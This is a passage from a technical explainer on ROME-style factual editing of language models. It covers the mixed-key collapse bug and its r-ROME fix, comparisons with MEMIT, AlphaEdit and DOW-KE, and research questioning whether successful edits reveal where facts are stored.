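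Almost all of that loss is probably in the paraphrases. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL with averaged keys, then compared them with the same edits made using keys from the bare prompt. Efficacy and locality differed by less than a point, but the paraphrase score was 95.8% with averaged keys and 88.7% with bare-prompt keys. On GPT-J the paraphrase gap was only 2 points.

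These paraphrases are a mild test. Hase, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject and change only the text around it, often by putting an unrelated sentence in front. The random prefixes imitate much the same variation.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, varied the input more. For 100 CounterFact facts in Llama-2, they used another language model to produce ten rephrasings of each subject's name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They also added 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompts. They measured k′ᵀC⁻¹k*, normalized so that the original key scores 1. With the added text, the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. For rephrased names, they were mostly below 0.4, and some were no higher than the scores for random keys.

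If the normalization divides by q, these scores are the interference ratios, and an edit about Slovenia adds less than 40% of its residual to the output for most of the country's other names. If the normalization also divides out the length of k′, the scores are cosines between whitened keys, and the interference ratios can be somewhat higher or lower than the scores.

A longer residual would make up for a low ratio, but it would also enlarge the shift for every other subject. Yan and colleagues express this as two bounds. The overlap with k* must exceed a minimum for every way of naming the subject and stay under a maximum for every other subject, and both bounds shrink as v* grows. Their proof connects the edited layer to the prediction through a single attention layer, so the bounds won't be accurate for a deep model, but the conflict between editing every name for the subject and leaving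 other subjects unchanged doesn't depend on that simplification. They found large overlaps between some different people, including Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. If a nickname for Jordan had a ratio of 0.3 and Bryant's name had 0.4, any nonzero r would shift the output for Bryant's name more than the output for the nickname.

To fix this, they stop using the model's own keys. They train a small module that gives all names for a subject nearly the same key, along with a gate that controls which tokens the edit applies to. This raised success on rephrased, shuffled and long-context prompts by up to 66.4 percentage points, but it adds a trained component to the model.

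An edit whose key is computed from the subject's name can't be relied on to change responses to prompts that never name the subject. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Completing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" uses a different association from completing "The Space Needle is in", so changing both takes two edits.

### Two keys in one formula

The derivation uses the same k* everywhere, but ROME's published code, as described earlier, combines two keys: k̄, the average over prefixes, and k°, the key from the bare edit prompt. Gupta and colleagues write out the update that the code computes:

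Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / s, where s = k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°

The edit is exact for the bare prompt. For the averaged key, with q̄ = k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄, the result is

Ŵk̄ = Wk̄ + (q̄/s)(v* − Wk°)

According to the derivation, the output here should be v*. If k° and k̄ are similar, q̄/s is close to 1 and the error is small. If they are nearly orthogonal after whitening, s is close to zero and the shift becomes very large.

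The damage to other inputs follows from the cost formula. The total squared change over the preserved keys is ‖v* − Wk°‖²q̄/s². The smallest possible change for an exact edit at k° is ‖v* − Wk°‖² divided by the score of k°, so the code's update costs

1/cos²θ

times the minimum, where θ is the angle between the two whitened keys. A cosine of 0.9 adds only 23%, but a cosine of 0.01 multiplies the cost by 10,000.

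The toy memory with old keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) shows the effect. Let k̄ = (1, 0), k° = (1, 0.9) and v* = (1, 2). Then C⁻¹k̄ = (1, −1), s = 0.1 and v* − Wk° = (0, 1.1), which gives

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [11, −10]]

The bare key correctly returns (1, 2), but the averaged key returns (1, 11). The total squared change at the old keys is 121, compared with a minimum of about 1.5.

Real edits sometimes fail in this way. After certain single edits, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could only repeat one word. Gupta and colleagues traced these failures to the mixed keys, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same cause in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that broke the model and 9.60 for ordinary ones. The numerator was also about twice as large for the harmful edits, so the weight change was roughly 500 times the usual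 size. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 69 to about 26,000 in the worst case.

In nearly all of these edits, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its key is unlike the keys at all later positions. Adding a prefix moves the subject to a later position, so k̄ is an ordinary key but k° is not. Llama models usually don't collapse because a special marker comes before the text, and Yang and colleagues could make them collapse by removing it.

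The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. On GPT-J, it raised the overall score from 89.3 to 92.2 for 5,000 separate edits, and from 57.5 to 80.2 for the same edits made one after another. On GPT-2 XL, separate edits scored about the same with either version.

The correction prevents the collapse but doesn't make the failed edits succeed. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, perplexity stayed near its original level, but the efficacy of these edits was only 5.2% in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J. The test prompts still begin with the subject, and the corrected edit writes only the fraction s/q̄ of the residual there. The small s that made the original update too large now makes this fraction very small. Efficacy rose to 100% in both models when the test prompts began with one of the random prefixes. No single key can represent these subjects both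 at the start of a prompt and after a prefix, in either version of the code.

### From one layer's output to the model's answers

ROME's search for v* tests each candidate by running the whole model, and the exact constraint makes the edited matrix return the chosen v* at k*. At k*, the edit therefore has the effect that the search measured. ROME doesn't similarly test whether the edit preserves the model's behavior for other keys. The formula keeps the squared change in W's output small, but it doesn't account for how later layers respond to that change.

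Methods that spread an edit over several layers also lose the guarantee for the new fact. In *DOW-KE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the intended change in the hidden state arrives when AlphaEdit modifies layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. About 33% was missing after the last layer. Each layer wrote only about half its assigned share, because its update balances the new fact against other terms, and later layers changed the direction of what earlier layers had written.

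The first of these causes seems to matter more. Writing half of each share would by itself leave 25% missing, as calculated earlier for MEMIT, so only the remaining 8 percentage points or so would come from the layers in between. Editing a single layer removes the problem under ROME's exact constraint, but not in AlphaEdit. Chen and colleagues remark that the problem disappears with a single edited layer, yet in their own measurements AlphaEdit's gap was largest in that case.

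A gap of this kind isn't necessarily harmful. Multiplying AlphaEdit's finished update by a constant moved efficacy and paraphrase scores in the opposite direction to locality. The best overall score came at a factor of 0.9, which writes slightly less of the target than the full update does.

DOW-KE instead searches for the weight changes themselves. For a batch of facts, MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's updates both have the form RB, where the matrix B determines which inputs the update affects and the residuals R determine what it adds to their outputs. DOW-KE computes B in advance from the keys, then uses gradient descent to adjust R at all the edited layers together so that the edited model predicts the new answers. For one fact in one layer, this amounts to fixing the direction and searching numerically for Λ, as Bau and colleagues did with their image generators in 2020.

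The fairest test compares DOW-KE's search, which optimizes the final output, with AlphaEdit's local targets under the same rule for choosing protected directions. On Llama-3-8B, with locality nearly equal (77.9 and 77.6), optimizing the final output raised the paraphrase score from 90.1 to 95.6. So fitting a local target does lose some generalization to paraphrases.

This advantage concerns the new facts. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", but it does not measure the model's answers about other subjects. DOW-KE protects those answers by removing common key directions from B and common output directions from the update, which again relies on statistics from single layers. This comparison has not yet shown that a small change measured by those statistics means a small change in behaviour.

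The full comparison covers 2,000 facts, written in 20 successive batches of 100. These are the overall scores:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | Llama-3-8B, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 57.7 | 1.2 | 54.5 | 21.8 | 52.8 | 26.3 |
| MEMIT | 59.9 | 26.1 | 82.6 | 55.0 | 77.4 | 46.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 57.4 | 89.2 | 53.8 | 83.9 | 49.3 |
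| BLUE | 89.3 | 57.0 | 89.3 | 54.2 | 89.5 | 50.0 |
| DOW-KE | 90.8 | 60.3 | 90.9 | 61.1 | 87.7 | 54.4 |

DOW-KE has the best score in five of the six columns, and BLUE has the best score in the other. Chen and colleagues copied the scores of the other methods from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect different set-ups.

ROME's row probably understates how well the formula can work. ROME scores 54.5 on GPT-J, close to the 57.5 that Gupta and colleagues measured for the original code after 5,000 successive edits. They measured 80.2 for r-ROME, which is not far below MEMIT's score in this table. Mixed keys may therefore cause much of ROME's apparent weakness on GPT-J. They are a less convincing explanation for Llama-3, because the marker at the start of the text should prevent that kind of collapse. The lack of any protection for earlier edits is a likelier cause there.

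### ROME's results in 2022

ROME was partly a test of the hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs store facts. Meng and colleagues treated an edit that generalizes without changing other facts as evidence that they had found where the fact is stored.

On 10,000 zsRE questions, ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL had an efficacy of 99.8% and a paraphrase score of 88.1%, compared with 22.2% and 21.3% for the unedited model. Specificity, the accuracy on an unrelated question, was 24.2% before and after editing. This is a weak test of specificity, because Meng and colleagues drew the unrelated questions from a large pool instead of choosing questions about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well, with an efficacy of 99.6%, a paraphrase score of 82.1% and a specificity of 23.2%.

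"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact to make the differences visible. The table shows the 2022 results for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, with each fact edited separately. KE and MEND use an auxiliary network trained to predict weight changes, and Knowledge Neurons modifies a few selected neurons.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Locality | Overall |
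|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
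| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Of the methods compared, only ROME handled paraphrases without changing neighbouring facts. In a human evaluation of 50 edits, 15 volunteers compared ROME's text with text from constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

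Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with paraphrase scores peaking at layer 18. This was the same region they had found in the noise experiments, and they concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

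That conclusion comes from comparing averages over many facts. If it is right, it should also hold for individual facts. An edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact that the noise experiment locates in layer 6 than for a fact it locates elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts how well a ROME edit works at a given layer, using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact and layer, they corrupted the input, restored the clean MLP outputs around that layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then made a ROME edit at the layer and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between the two measurements was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance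 in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this is a ceiling effect. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible rise at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and for fine-tuning and MEMIT. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where knowing the fact's location ought to help. Across all tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise on the subject, a task nearly identical to the tracing experiment.

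Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. ROME's algebra makes this plausible. The stored values V drop out of the derivation, so the formula doesn't depend on whether this layer originally supplied "Seattle". The search for v* accepts any layer output that makes the model produce "Paris", whatever the other layers add, and the constraint can then be met at any layer with a nonzero key. High efficacy therefore shows that later layers respond to a vector at that point, which would be true even if the original fact were stored elsewhere.

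Meng and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. This would explain why edits succeed at several of them. But if it is true, we can't tell from a successful edit which of these layers the model used to store the fact. The conjecture also doesn't explain why edits succeeded at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are outside the middle layers.

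Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extend the doubt to another behaviour and another part of the model. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, answer more truthfully by changing the outputs of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A standard method picks the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. With this method, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

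The evidence disappeared when they replaced the fixed vectors with the best edits training could find. Editing sixteen random heads then often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as training every layer's attention output matrix. Of 24 heads tested one at a time, five were as effective as training all those matrices, and none of the five had stood out in the selection. The original difference had come from a weak editing method that happened to suit the selected heads.

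This experiment didn't involve ROME, and truthfulness is a broad tendency that many parts of a model could plausibly influence. Changing where the model places one landmark, without moving its neighbours, is a narrower task, so fewer parts of the model may be able to do it. But ROME optimizes v* separately for every fact, and Wang and Veitch found that optimization made the location of the edit irrelevant.

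The location of an edit affects its quality, whether or not it shows where the fact is stored. When Meng and colleagues edited attention weights in the late layers instead, GPT-2 XL repeated the new answer to the original prompt but didn't apply it to other wordings. Hase and colleagues also credit the noise experiments with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They add that testing this fact by fact would give stronger evidence than comparing averages.
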